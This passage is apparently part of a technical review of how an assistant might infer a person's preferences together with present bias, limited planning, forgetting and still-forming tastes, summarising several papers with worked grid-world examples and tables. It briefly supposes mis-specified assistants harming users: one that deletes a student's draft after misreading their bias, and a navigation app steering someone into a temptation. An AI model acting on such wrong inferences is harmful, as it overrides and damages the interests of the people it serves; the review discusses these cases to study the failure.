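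Gul and Pesendorfer count the cost of self-control as a loss to the person, and in Fudenberg and Levine's 2006 model both selves bear it. Peysakhovich's agent also subtracts this cost when choosing, but he proposes judging interventions by system 2's utility and doesn't say whether that includes the cost. An assistant that left it out would assign no value to removing a temptation that the person always resists.

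## Inferring preferences, beliefs and present bias together

Peysakhovich gave his models the true discount rates and tried one kind of agent at a time. An assistant in ordinary use knows neither the discount rate nor the kind of agent, so it has to estimate how someone discounts from the same few choices it uses to estimate what they want. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) shows how to do both at once on a small scale. Its agents may hold false beliefs ("ignorant") and may discount hyperbolically ("inconsistent"). The paper is concerned with cases like someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets smoking. A model could predict this person's behaviour well and still fail to identify what they value.

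One method starts with a program that simulates an agent with given tastes, beliefs and biases. It puts a probability distribution on these settings, then infers which of them would have made the program do what the person did.

### An agent written as a program

The simulated agent chooses by the softmax rule, with one extra ingredient, a delay d. This is the number of steps between now and the moment of the choice. The probability of taking action a in state s, considered from d steps away, is

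C(a; s, d) ∝ exp(α EU(s, a, d))

where α is the choice precision and ∝ means "proportional to". The expected utility EU has a recursive definition:

EU(s, a, d) = R(s, a) / (1 + kd) + E[EU(s′, a′, d + 1)]

The first term is the reward for this step, reduced by hyperbolic discounting of strength k. The second is the average value of everything that follows, where s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the agent takes there. When the agent actually acts, d is 0.

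To work out the second term, the program has to predict a′, so it runs a simulation of the agent's own future choice. The two types of agent differ only in the delay that this simulation uses:

- naive: a′ ∼ C(s′, d + 1)
- sophisticated: a′ ∼ C(s′, 0)

The naive agent assumes its future self will weigh the options as they look from today. The sophisticated agent assumes its future self will weigh them as they look when it chooses, which is correct because the agent always acts at delay 0. I use "naive" and "sophisticated" as in the gym example, not as Peysakhovich does. In the program that Evans and colleagues print, one function picks actions and another computes expected utility, and each calls the other. The program implements the naive agent, and replacing "delay+1" with 0 in the line that simulates the next action makes the agent sophisticated.

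Skalse and Abate prove that under hyperbolic discounting, two sophisticated plans for the same problem can have different values, because a plan's value can depend on how the agent breaks ties between equally good actions. The softmax rule removes this ambiguity by giving tied actions equal probability.

Evans and colleagues wrote their agents in WebPPL, a probabilistic programming language. The programmer describes a random process, and the language has built-in methods for inferring which settings probably produced a given output. Anyone who can program a quirk of planning can therefore run inference on it without deriving a new algorithm. FHI, the Oxford institute where Evans worked, later announced an online book in which readers can edit and run such agents in the browser.

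### Two walks to lunch

The agent in their examples walks across a grid to eat at a vegetarian café, a noodle shop, or one of two branches of a donut chain, D1 and D2. D1 is slightly closer to the starting point, and D2 is beside the shortest path to the café.

Alice sets off along the shortest path to the café, turns off when she gets near D2, and eats a donut. This is odd whichever she prefers, because she should have kept going if she wanted the café and gone to D1 if she wanted a donut. Beth reaches the café by a longer route that stays away from D2.

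Evans and colleagues explain both walks in words, which can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose that a donut gives a reward of 10 on arrival, and that the café gives nothing on arrival but 18 one step later. The model allows each restaurant an immediate and a delayed reward so that it can represent food that is especially tempting at close range. Suppose also that k = 1 and the agent's choices have almost no noise.

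| Plan | Steps to arrive | Value seen from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Donut at D1 | 7 | 10/8 = 1.25 |
| Donut at D2 | 8 | 10/9 = 1.11 |
| Café, past D2 | 9 | 18/11 = 1.64 |
| Café, by the longer route | 11 | 18/13 = 1.38 |

After seven steps along the short path, D2 is one step away and the café is two. The donut is now worth 10/2 = 5 and the café 18/4 = 4.5, so an agent standing there takes the donut. Alice is naive. At the start, she expects her later self to value the donut at 1.11 and the café at 1.64, and so to walk past the donut. Beth is sophisticated, so she expects her later self to compare 5 with 4.5 and take the donut. For her, the short path leads to the donut at D2, which is worth 1.11 from the start, and the longer route is her best remaining option.

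Evans and colleagues point out that Beth would go straight to D1 if the longer route did not exist. They add that she could also take the short path if she liked the café enough to know that she would resist. With the numbers above, that requires a café reward of more than 20.

### Tastes and discount rates that fit each walk

An assistant that sees only the walk has to reason backwards from it to what produced it. The next table gives the café rewards that produce each walk, with the donut's reward fixed at 10 and the distances unchanged.

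| k | Café rewards that produce Alice's walk | Café rewards that produce Beth's walk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13.3 to 16.7 | 15.6 to 16.7 |
| 1 | 13.8 to 20 | 16.3 to 20 |
| 2 | 14.0 to 23.3 | 16.7 to 23.3 |

Below each range the agent goes to D1, and above it the agent takes the short path and eats at the café. Alice's walk therefore implies that she prefers the café to donuts, but not by enough to resist them. The café rewards that would explain Beth's walk depend on her discount rate, k. A larger k makes D2 harder to pass, so higher café rewards can also explain her walk. If k is a third or less, no café reward makes the longer route worthwhile.

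Evans and colleagues found the same pattern when they ran the inference. They inferred from Alice's walk that she either chooses very noisily or is naive, and that if she is naive, the café's reward must be slightly higher than the donut's. In the best explanations of Beth's walk, the café's reward and k were in balance.

The full set of unknowns is θ = (p(s), R, Y, k, α). Here p(s) is the agent's belief about the state of the world, and Y is its type, which is naive, sophisticated or free of discounting. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each combination after the agent has taken the actions a₀ to a_T:

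P(θ | a₀…a_T) ∝ P(a₀…a_T | θ) P(θ)

The first factor is the probability that an agent with settings θ would take exactly those steps, which is computed by running the program. The second is the prior, for which Evans and colleagues gave each unknown an independent uniform distribution on a bounded interval. The resulting distribution over θ is the posterior.

### A closed noodle shop

An agent can also behave strangely because it is wrong about the world. To allow for this, Evans and colleagues model an agent that plans using its beliefs rather than the true state. The agent starts with a prior p(s) over states, updates it after each new observation o by p(s | o) ∝ p(s) p(o | s), and averages expected utility over the states it thinks possible.

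If the noodle shop has closed and Beth may not have known, she may have taken the longer route because she wanted noodles, found the shop shut and settled for the café. Under the posterior, both this explanation and temptation remain possible, and the unknowns depend on each other. If Beth was confident that the shop was open, her walk is most plausible when she likes noodles a lot. If she thought it was closed, her walk is equally plausible however much she likes them.

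The inference favours explanations that don't depend on a coincidence, which often counts against present bias. Suppose that a naive agent with tastes in the right range takes Alice's walk 40% of the time, but that only a tenth of naive agents under the prior have such tastes and the rest never take it. The average naive agent then takes the walk 4% of the time. If agents who have never heard of D1 take it 10% of the time, ignorance is the better explanation by 10 to 4, even though the right naive agent fits far better than they do. (These percentages are invented too.)

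Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, handle false beliefs without listing them. They study systems that learn from people's choices between short clips of behaviour. In one example, a person wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly and prefers a clip in which it heads left, wrongly believing that a robot leaving the grid on the left will reappear on the right. A system that assumes the person understands the grid will infer that there is something valuable at the left edge. Marklund and Van Roy instead score a clip as the sum of its rewards plus V, the person's own estimate of how well things will go afterwards, and learn both parts from the choices. The mistake about the grid then ends up in V, and they prove that, under two axioms, the learned rewards still rank outcomes as the person does.

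This is simpler than writing down every belief a person might have, but the score doesn't account for a person whose ranking changes as a reward gets closer. Evans and colleagues' approach does, but the program can only find explanations that somebody has written into it. For this reason, *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, a 2019 paper whose examples include naive and sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, tries to learn the bias from data. It also acknowledges that a designer who knew the possible biases would do better to use that knowledge.

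### Two donuts and one vegetarian lunch

One walk provides little evidence, so Evans and colleagues also considered an agent who goes out to eat three times. The layout changes slightly each time, with a road closed in one version and a third donut shop in another. The agent eats at the donut chain twice and at the café once, and the café visit is the same walk as Beth's.

An observer who counted meals would infer that this agent prefers donuts. A version of the model without time inconsistency would infer the same, but it has to treat the café visit as noise and makes vague predictions about what the agent will do next. The full model gave a probability of 0.59 (95% interval ±0.05) that the agent prefers the café.

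Beth is an example of how this can happen. She values the café at 18 and a donut at 10, but she eats at D1 whenever every route to the café passes D2. How often she eats donuts therefore depends on the map as well as her tastes. An agent who simply preferred donuts would never have a reason to take the longer route to the café.

Still, 0.59 is a weak conclusion. If the prior treated the two restaurants alike, three lunches raised the probability only from 0.50 to 0.59. The figure also depends on the prior for noise. It rose when Evans and colleagues gave very noisy agents a lower prior probability, because noise is the main rival explanation for the single café visit.

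### Comparing the program with human judges

Alice and Beth are invented, so there are no true preferences to check these inferences against. Evans and colleagues instead compared the inferences with the judgements of people who looked at the same walks, because they reasoned that people have long practice at inferring each other's preferences in simple, familiar situations.

In the first experiment, 120 subjects in two groups saw either Alice's walk or Beth's. The instructions told them that the agent had accurate beliefs, and they had seen two earlier walks that suggested a liking for the café. They rated four explanations on a scale from 1 to 3. Subjects gave the highest ratings to giving in to temptation for Alice and to avoiding temptation for Beth, ahead of explanations such as wanting variety or liking donuts. The set-up favoured this result, because the earlier walks made it hard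 to argue that Alice simply likes donuts and the instructions ruled out ignorance.

The second experiment removed both kinds of help. Thirty-one subjects saw a version of Alice's walk and 40 a version of Beth's, with the noodle shop closed, and they wrote explanations in their own words. The researchers sorted these into categories that matched settings of the program. For example, "she thought the noodle shop was open" corresponded to an agent that gave this a probability above 0.85. The program's three leading explanations for each walk matched the subjects'. But false beliefs and plain preferences (such as liking D2's donuts better than D1's) now ranked above time inconsistency, for the reason the 10 to 4 example illustrates. Temptation was the leading explanation of Alice's lunch only among people who already knew something about her.

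In the third experiment, 50 subjects saw the three lunches and said which restaurant the agent preferred. Evans and colleagues report that 54% chose the café, with a 95% interval of 7 points either way. That interval, 47% to 61%, includes one half. It also looks too narrow. Seven points is roughly one standard error for 54% of 50 people, so a 95% interval would extend about 14 points either way, from 40% to 68%. If the subjects had chosen at random, 27 or more of them (54%) would have picked the café about one time in three.

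The result is evidence against the idea that people judge by counting meals, since nearly everyone would then have picked donuts. But it can't distinguish subjects who inferred a preference for the café despite the donut meals from subjects who guessed. The 54% also isn't much of a match for the program's 0.59, because 54% is a share of people and 0.59 is a degree of confidence. If all 50 subjects had been 59% confident in the café and had picked the option they thought more likely, all 50 would have picked the café.

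Even perfect agreement would have shown only that the program makes the same inferences about Alice as people do. People may misread each other, and a program that matched them would repeat their mistakes. Evans and colleagues' two priorities for further work are finding a better standard than human judgement and using more realistic settings.

### Advice that would follow

The paper covers only inference. In a talk about the work, Evans and colleagues say that a system that could infer biases and preferences together might help people overcome their biases, but they don't say how. The advice in the next table is an extrapolation from their results, and they didn't propose or test it.

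| What the assistant has seen | Explanation it would favour | Advice that would follow |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's walk, after earlier visits to the café | She is naive and prefers the café | Before she leaves, suggest a route that avoids D2 |
| Alice's walk alone | She doesn't know about D1, or prefers D2 | Mention that D1 is closer |
| Beth's walk, after earlier visits to the café | She is sophisticated and prefers the café | Leave her route alone |
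| Beth's walk alone, with the noodle shop closed | She thought that the noodle shop was open | Tell her that it has closed |
| Three lunches, two of them donuts | She may prefer the café (0.59) | Ask her |

The timing of advice to Alice matters. At the start of the walk she prefers the café and would welcome a route to it. A reminder at the door of D2 would come when she prefers the donut.

A navigation app that assumes Beth chooses rationally could harm her by trying to help. It would offer her the short path to save her a detour of two steps. With the rewards above, she would then stop at D2, three steps sooner than she would have reached the café, and get a donut worth 10 instead of a lunch worth 18. Beth would probably decline the suggestion, since she took the detour on purpose, but she couldn't decline if the app drove her there.

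Telling somebody that the noodle shop has closed is safe under every explanation in the table, because it does no harm if she already knew. Steering her towards the café is riskier. If the assistant has a 0.59 probability of being right, steering is worthwhile only if the benefit of being right is more than about 0.7 times the harm of being wrong. Asking her would often be less risky.

Simulations provide some evidence that inferring biases improves advice. The 2022 paper *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* tested assistants that advise an agent whose goals and biases they don't know at first, on tasks such as planning a day trip and managing stock under uncertain demand. An assistant that inferred the agent's biases and allowed for them did better than one that did not. The agents were programs, so the result depends on whether the designers included the right kinds of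 bias.

### What makes the inference expensive

Evans and colleagues replaced each continuous unknown with a grid of values and evaluated every combination. This gives an exact answer for the grid but is practical only for tiny problems. Suppose the unknowns are an immediate and a delayed reward for both the café and the donuts, plus k, α and the agent's belief about the noodle shop. With ten values for each of these seven unknowns and three types of agent, there are 30 million candidates, and the program has to plan the walk for each one.

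Planning also takes more computation for hyperbolic agents. An exponential discounter needs one value for each state, but a hyperbolic discounter values the same state differently at different delays, so a twelve-step walk needs roughly twelve times as many values. The number of states is a problem for rational-actor inference too. Rawat and Rust explain that it grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe a situation. Six variables with ten possible settings each give a million states.

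Faster software has helped. According to MIT, a model of this kind could take weeks to write and sometimes days to run before its researchers built a language called memo. *A Domain-Specific Probabilistic Programming Language for Reasoning about Reasoning* (Chandra, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents memo as a language for programs that simulate other minds, including agents that simulate their own future selves. The language keeps the exact enumeration of WebPPL models but turns it into operations on large arrays, which graphics processors can carry out in parallel. Memo's project page reports speedups of 3,000 times or more. If each unknown has ten possible values, a 3,000-fold speedup allows between three and four more unknowns in the same running time. That would help with a richer lunch problem, but it would not be enough to model a person's week on a video site.

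Larger problems need approximations, and recent work has applied them to biases close to present bias. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) infer what a driver tends to overlook, such as ice on the road. They train a single neural network to drive, then hide objects from it to see how a driver who had missed them would behave, so they don't have to solve a new planning problem for every candidate bias. They used scenes from real traffic, but the drivers whose biases they inferred were simulated. In principle, a network that took k and the agent's type as inputs could do the same for hyperbolic discounters.

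*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) infers a reward function together with how far ahead people look at each moment, a limit on planning of the kind the next section covers. Its data come from 52 people who crossed a simulated road and 47 who overtook cars on a simulated highway. On games held back from training, the method predicted the next action correctly 65% of the time on the road and 72% on the highway, against 55% and 63% for a standard method that assumes unlimited foresight. The model has no term for present bias, and, as the smoker example shows, better prediction doesn't establish that the inferred rewards are right.

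No method published in 2025 or 2026 appears to infer rewards and hyperbolic or β–δ discounting together at anything like this scale. Researchers have solved parts of the problem separately:

- *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, from 2022, infers the discount function from a person's choices, but needs to know the rewards already.
- *Structural Approach to Guiding a Present-Biased Agent*, from 2026, works out how to get a present-biased agent to finish a series of tasks, but takes β as given.
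- *Decoupling Time and Risk*, also from 2026, trains neural networks to plan under general discount functions. Its agents are time-consistent, so they would not reproduce Alice's change of mind.
- *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, from October 2026, fits preferences along with discounting, short-sighted planning and several kinds of error, much as Evans and colleagues proposed. Its subjects are language models, and it uses a fixed discount factor.

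Economists have come closest to inferring preferences, beliefs and present bias together, using data on real decisions. Fang and Wang estimated present bias from women's decisions about mammograms, and others have used similar models for welfare benefits and for the purchase of insecticide-treated bed nets. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2025) examines how well such estimation can work for sophisticated agents, who foresee their own present bias. The usual approach relies on circumstances that change a person's future prospects without changing what an option is worth today. If the prospects improve and the person's choice barely changes, the person discounts the future heavily.

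Abbring and colleagues show that such data usually narrow β and δ down to a finite number of possible pairs. But they find that in samples of realistic size, only the product βδ can be estimated precisely. In a choice between now and later, βδ is the weight on the next period, so a somewhat lower β with a somewhat higher δ predicts nearly the same behaviour. The difference between a low β and a low δ matters for an assistant because a person with a low δ and no present bias is impatient and content to be so, while a person with a low β may want help keeping to a plan.

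They conclude that researchers estimating these models should look directly for preference reversals, which distinguish present bias from impatience. One promising source of evidence is people's willingness to restrict their own later choices, as the sophisticated agent did when it signed the gym's penalty contract. To their knowledge, nobody had yet formally used that evidence to estimate such models.

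## Agents limited in planning, memory and knowledge

Even without temptation, people may fail to get what they want because they can't plan far enough ahead, have forgotten something, or don't yet know what they like. Suppose an agent can go left or right. Going left earns a reward of 1 after one step and ends the walk. Going right earns nothing for three steps and 5 on the fourth. The agent doesn't discount future rewards, but it plans only two steps ahead, so it sees no reward on the right and goes left.

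Rational-actor inference has to explain this walk by the agent's tastes. An agent with these rewards that planned perfectly, with a choice precision of α = 1, would go left less than 2% of the time. After a few such walks, the best-fitting reward function therefore ranks the left above the right. An assistant that relied on it would help the agent get more of the reward of 1 on the left, when the agent only needed to be told about the reward of 5 on the right.

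If the assistant can also adjust the discount factor, it can explain the choice by supposing that the agent knows about the 5 but is too impatient to walk to it. Any γ below about 0.58 produces the same choice. Some researchers treat the two explanations as one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) represents a short planning horizon by a small discount factor, and tries to recover one reward function from several experts whose discount factors are unknown. But the two explanations predict different choices when the reward changes. An agent with γ = 0.5 would go right for any reward above 8, while the agent that plans two steps ahead would not go right even for a reward of 500. An observer who could rearrange the paths would learn more than one who watched the same fork repeatedly. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via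 Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) studies how to choose environments that reveal limits on people's planning.

### Inferring how far somebody plans

Under the softmax rule, the probability of an action depends on how good the action is, not on how hard it is to work out how good it is. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) illustrates the problem with three mazes. In the first, the only star is blue, and the agent goes to it. The second also has an orange star, and the agent goes to that one instead. In the third, the orange star is no further away than before, but the route to it is harder to find, and the agent goes to the blue star. No reward function makes all three walks optimal, and softmax noise can't explain why the agent chose differently in the second and third mazes. A limit on how far the agent searches explains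 all three choices.

Their model gives the agent a budget b, which is the amount of searching it does before it acts, and infers the budget together with the rewards:

P(a | s) = Σ_b p(b) π(a | s; R, b)

Here π(a | s; R, b) is the probability that an agent with reward function R chooses action a after searching for b steps, and p(b) is how often the agent uses that budget. A search that goes twenty steps deep passes through every smaller depth on the way, so computing all twenty answers takes no more computation than computing the last one. The same is true of any planning method that an agent can stop at any moment and still get an answer from.

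Jacob and colleagues tested their model on five simulated agents that walked through mazes with five exits, using search budgets of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 steps. The model recovered the budgets almost perfectly. It predicted the agents' next action in new states 44% of the time, against 20% for a softmax model, whose estimates did not differ significantly between the agents with budgets of 1 and 20. Jacob and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to the inferred rewards, although some errors were unavoidable because the agents chose partly at random. They don't report how close the inferred rewards were to the true ones, though an assistant needs to know the rewards at least as much as the budgets.

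The tests on people also give more evidence about limits than about goals. From roughly 75,000 moves in human chess games, the model inferred that stronger players search more, and that players search more against strong opponents and when they have more time. These results are sensible, but everyone in the data was trying to win, so there was no goal to infer. The model also predicted only slightly more moves than the best earlier approach, 44.2% against 43.8%. In a game where one player describes a colour and another picks it out, the model did slightly worse than the softmax version when Jacob and colleagues grouped rounds by difficulty, and almost as well when they grouped them by skill.

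To infer how far ahead people look at each moment, Kim and colleagues train a set of policies that share one reward function and differ only in how many steps of reward they add up before using a learned estimate for the rest. At each state, the method infers which mixture of these policies the person seems to be using. The learned estimate matters at the fork, where an agent with a rough sense that the right-hand path usually turns out well might take it without seeing the 5.

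### Goals behind plans that fail

Someone who plans badly may never reach their goal, and an observer who looks only at where they end up will then infer the wrong goal. At 18 months, children can infer the goal of an adult whose plan they have just seen fail, and will help the adult reach it. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) tried to give machines this ability in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*.

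In one example, an agent wants a blue gem behind locked doors, and each key opens only one door. The agent needs to collect two more keys first, but it uses its only key on the nearest door and gets stuck. Methods that assume people can always reach their goals would then rule out the blue gem as its goal. A person watching would conclude that the agent wanted the blue gem and hadn't thought it through.

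The agent in their model plans in bursts:

1. It draws a random search budget, which limits how many states it will examine. Middling budgets are the most likely.
2. It searches towards its goal, usually trying the most promising states first, until the budget runs out.
3. It follows the partial plan to the point the search had reached.
4. It searches again when the plan runs out or something unexpected happens.

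To infer the agent's goal from its moves, the observer keeps a set of guesses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan. After each move, the observer gives more weight to the guesses that predicted it and less to the others. The observer extends a plan only when the agent reaches the end of it, so it never has to work out a complete plan for every possible goal. In the gem world, this took an average of 0.86 seconds per step, compared with 154 seconds for a standard form of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning.

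Three quarters of the way through each walk, the method ranked the right gem first in 74% of cases. The standard method did no better than chance (33%), mostly because its planning calculations hadn't finished. A version of it that knew in advance which states the agent would visit got 80%. In a small taxi world where the standard method could finish, it got 92%, against 67% for the new method. On accuracy alone, the evidence for modelling bursts of planning is mixed.

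There is better evidence on whether the method's inferences match people's when an agent makes mistakes. Eight subjects watched ten walks, six of them flawed, and said which gem they thought the agent wanted. The method's probabilities correlated with their judgments at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for the standard method with advance knowledge. When an agent turned back to fetch a key it had forgotten, people and the new method both switched to the blue gem. The standard method continued to rate another gem as most likely because it treats turning back as noise. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested their method on walks by five people. It identified the goal in 79% of cases in the gem world and 73% in a world of lettered blocks.

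The method always chose from a list of 3 to 20 goals, depending on the world, and treated each goal as final. A real assistant would have to write the list itself, and people's goals are often steps towards other goals.

### A memory that fades

A forgetful person can look indecisive. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, give the example of someone who checks several odd places for their phone because they misremember where they last had it. The paper models such a person as choosing well given a corrupted memory.

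Their test is a T-shaped maze. The agent has to see an object in a room at the bottom, walk up the corridor and turn towards the matching object at the top. At every step, each stored sighting has some chance of vanishing, which is called the forgetting rate here. If the rate is 0.4 and the turn is five steps away, a single sighting has an 8% chance of lasting until then. With three sightings in a row, the chance that at least one lasts is 15%. The agent plans with its own forgetting in mind, so at a rate of 0.4 it lingers to collect more sightings. At 0.7 it goes back to check again, and at 1 it guesses without looking. An assistant that assumed perfect memory could conclude that the lingering agent likes the room and the guessing agent doesn't care about the goal.

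The assistant has to estimate the agent's fixed forgetting rate and its current memory, which changes at every step. It keeps a set of candidate rates and, for each rate, a set of guesses about what the agent remembers. After each move, it lets every guessed memory fade at its candidate rate, works out what an agent with that memory would believe, and checks how likely that agent was to make the move. Rates whose guesses predicted the move well gain weight. In simulations with candidate rates from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, the average error had fallen by 90% after 45 steps and was below 0.01 after 100. Some rates were hard to tell apart at first. For example, when the true rate was 0.4, the assistant thought for a time that it might be 0.6.

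Zhu and colleagues then let the assistant help. It can do nothing without penalty, remind the agent of something it saw for a small penalty, or suggest the next move for a larger one. Its score is the agent's reward minus these penalties, so it learns to help only when the help adds more reward than the penalty takes away. It rarely stepped in for agents with forgetting rates up to 0.3, and it gave a mixture of reminders and suggested moves to agents with rates between 0.4 and 0.8. From 0.9 upwards it mostly suggested moves, since an agent that forgets almost at once gains little from a reminder.

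The penalties on help represent the mental load on the user and the computing needed to produce the help. They don't count the person's loss of control when the assistant makes a decision for them, which is another reason one might prefer reminders. The simulated users also believed every reminder and accepted a suggested move whenever they were unsure enough. The assistant knew the goal from the start, as well as how the maze and the agent's memory worked, apart from the rate. The method infers a person's limits when their goal is known, but an assistant also has to infer the goal.

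### Learning the bias from data

All these methods depend on the designer guessing the right kind of limit. Rohin Shah and three colleagues illustrate the risk of a wrong guess in their 2019 paper *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. In their example, a student starts writing a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and misses the deadline after several late nights. An assistant that attributes this to hyperbolic discounting might decide that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that they can do it again.

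They therefore tried to learn how a person plans from the person's behaviour. Data alone can't settle this, because if the planning process could be anything at all, some process would make any reward function fit. They assume that people plan in the same way across similar tasks, and add one of two further assumptions:

- The assistant knows what the person wanted in some of the tasks. It trains a neural network to imitate the person's planning on 7,000 of these, then freezes the network and searches for the rewards that explain the person's behaviour in 1,000 others.
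- The person is close to rational. The network first learns to imitate simulated rational agents, and the assistant then adjusts the network and the rewards together until they fit the person's behaviour.

The simulated people walked around small grids with seven rewarding or harmful squares. Shah and colleagues measured the percentage of the possible reward an assistant would collect if it planned perfectly for the rewards it had inferred. The table gives that percentage for some of the simulated people. The methods in the first two columns assume how the person plans, and those in the last two learn it.

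| Simulated person | Exact planner, assumes rationality | Network, assumes softmax noise | Network, learned from known rewards | Network, learned without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 98.1 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 |
| Rational, with noise | 8.7 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 91.3 |
| Naive hyperbolic | 96.1 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 87.5 |
| Naive hyperbolic, with noise | 47.7 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 |
| Short-sighted | 87.5 | 77.0 | 81.0 | 82.6 |
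| Short-sighted, with noise | 83.4 | 90.8 | 95.6 | 91.9 |
| Average of all 12 people | 71.9 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 |

Shah and colleagues concluded that learning a person's bias worked better than assuming the wrong one, but that the neural network planned so poorly that it lost more than the learning gained. With a rational person, for example, the exact planner scored 98.1 and the network 86.9. The paper's full results look better for learning. The exact planner wins when people make no random errors but does very badly when they do, so the learned planners do much better on average. An exact planner that allowed for random errors might have closed that gap, but the results don't include one. The second method also needed the assumption that people are nearly rational. Without it, the assistant collected 2.6% of the possible reward.

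### When mistakes reveal more than good choices

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that an irrational person's behavior can often reveal more about what they want than a perfectly rational person's. They simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality, including short-sightedness, optimism and hyperbolic discounting, and gave the observer the correct model of each. In small random environments, every kind except a distorted sense of gains and losses had some setting at which the observer learned more about the person's rewards than it did from a rational person.

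Their driving simulation shows why. A driver has to merge between two cars, and the observer wants to know which of four reward functions the driver has, some of which put more weight on speed. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges in much the same way under all four. A driver who plans only three or five steps ahead merges when speed matters little and goes off the road to overtake when it matters a lot, so this driver's behaviour reveals more about the reward function. Guessing among the four gives a log loss, a measure of error, of 1.386. Watching the driver who planned seven steps ahead reduced it only to 1.383, while watching the driver who planned three steps ahead reduced it to 0.690.

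Noise in a person's choices can reveal how strongly they prefer one option to another. If someone always takes the better of two options, an observer learns which is better but not by how much. If they take it 73% of the time, and their choices follow a logit model with a known precision of 1, the observer can work out that it is better by about 1 unit of utility.

A person's irrationality can help an observer infer what they want, but only if the observer has a good model of it. When Chan and colleagues had the observer treat biased people as rational people with softmax noise, the results could be worse than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the prior. In many cases, though, an observer that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength did much better than one using the softmax model. An observer that confused a short planning horizon with a low discount factor also did better.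 For an assistant, recognising that a person is short-sighted may therefore matter more than knowing exactly how. But all the people were simulated, and Chan and colleagues say that an observer still needs a precise model to gain from irrationality rather than just limit the damage.

Some recent work takes the middle way that Shah and colleagues recommended between assuming a bias and learning everything from data. Kim and colleagues assume that people plan to a limited depth and estimate that depth from data, and Banerjee and colleagues assume that drivers overlook things and infer which things from data. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) uses no model of behaviour. Its user sets a limit on how far each person may fall short of the best result, and the method returns every reward function consistent with that limit. Applied to the fork, with the left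 worth 1 and a shortfall of up to 4 allowed, it would accept any value up to 5 for the right. That range includes the true value, but also values at which the agent was right to go left. Much of the field, including both literatures that Rawat and Rust survey, still starts from rational choice.

### People who are still finding out what they like

The methods so far assume that people know their own tastes. Someone new to films may watch comedies and documentaries for a month before discovering that they prefer thrillers, and a recommender that averages over that month will infer the wrong preferences. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study what an observer can infer about a person who is still learning what they like, and prove results for two kinds of learner.

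The first is a *no-regret* learner, whose average regret per choice shrinks towards zero. Regret is the total reward the learner would have got by always making the best choice, minus what it actually got. An observer can find out what such a learner likes best by predicting that its latest choice is its favourite. If the learner's regret after T choices is at most f(T), an observer who made the predicted choices would have a regret of at most 1 + f(T).

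In general, the observer can't learn anything more. Suppose the viewer only ever watches thrillers. They may love thrillers and hate the rest, or like everything equally. Either way, their regret is zero, so no amount of observation can distinguish the two cases. This would matter when the thrillers run out and the recommender has to pick something else.

The second learner chooses by the softmax rule, using its current estimate of how much it likes each option, which approaches the truth over time. How often it chooses each option therefore indicates how much it likes that option relative to the others. If the viewer's choices are 70% thrillers, 20% comedies and 10% documentaries, and α = 1, then thrillers are worth ln(70/20) = 1.25 more than comedies and 1.95 more than documentaries. Early experiments distort these shares, but the distortion shrinks as choices accumulate. Abdel Sadek and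 colleagues prove that the average error of this method shrinks to zero if the learner improves quickly enough. The guarantee is weak for options that the person rarely picks.

Both results require the learner to eventually choose correctly. The agent at the fork never does, because it never walks far enough to the right to discover the 5, and someone who gives in to the same temptation every evening may not either. Both results also assume that the observer only watches. A recommender that showed only thrillers after the first one could prevent the exploration that the results rely on. Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave open what an observer could gain by acting as well as watching.

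### Showing the consequences or changing the options

These models suggest that people who plan badly and people who are tempted need different kinds of help, though the papers did not test this inference. Suppose an assistant puts up a sign at the fork that reads "5, four steps ahead". The agent that plans two steps ahead now goes right. A tempted agent that discounts hyperbolically with k = 2 already knew about the 5, but at the fork it values the 5 at only 5/7 = 0.71, so it still takes the 1. It needs somebody to close the left-hand path, or a chance to close it in advance.

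The agent's response to the sign is also evidence about which kind of agent it is. Both a tempted agent and one that really prefers the left would ignore the sign. The assistant can tell them apart by asking two steps before the fork.

| Agent | Reads the sign at the fork | Offered the chance, two steps earlier, to close the left-hand path |
|---|---|---|
| Plans two steps ahead | goes right | has no need of it once it knows about the 5 |
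| Tempted, k = 2 | goes left | accepts if it foresees giving in (the 5 is worth 0.45 and the 1 is worth 0.20) |
| Prefers the left | goes left | refuses |

Suppose the assistant thinks the three kinds of agent are equally likely, and expects a short-sighted planner to go right 90% of the time after seeing the sign, and either of the others to do so 10% of the time. If the agent goes right, the probability that it is a short-sighted planner rises from 33% to 82%. If it goes left, that probability falls to 5%, and more signs would probably be a waste of effort. A forgetful agent would respond to the sign too, but would need it again next time.

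The sign has to give information rather than an instruction. Zhu and colleagues' simulated users accept a suggested move when they are unsure, so their obedience reveals their uncertainty rather than their goals. An agent that goes right because it has learned about the 5 reveals something about how much it values the 5. *Deviation-Based Learning* (2021) reaches a related result for recommenders that learn from users' departures from their advice. Telling users slightly more helps them choose and makes their choices more informative to the recommender.

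## Why behaviour alone does not settle what a person wants

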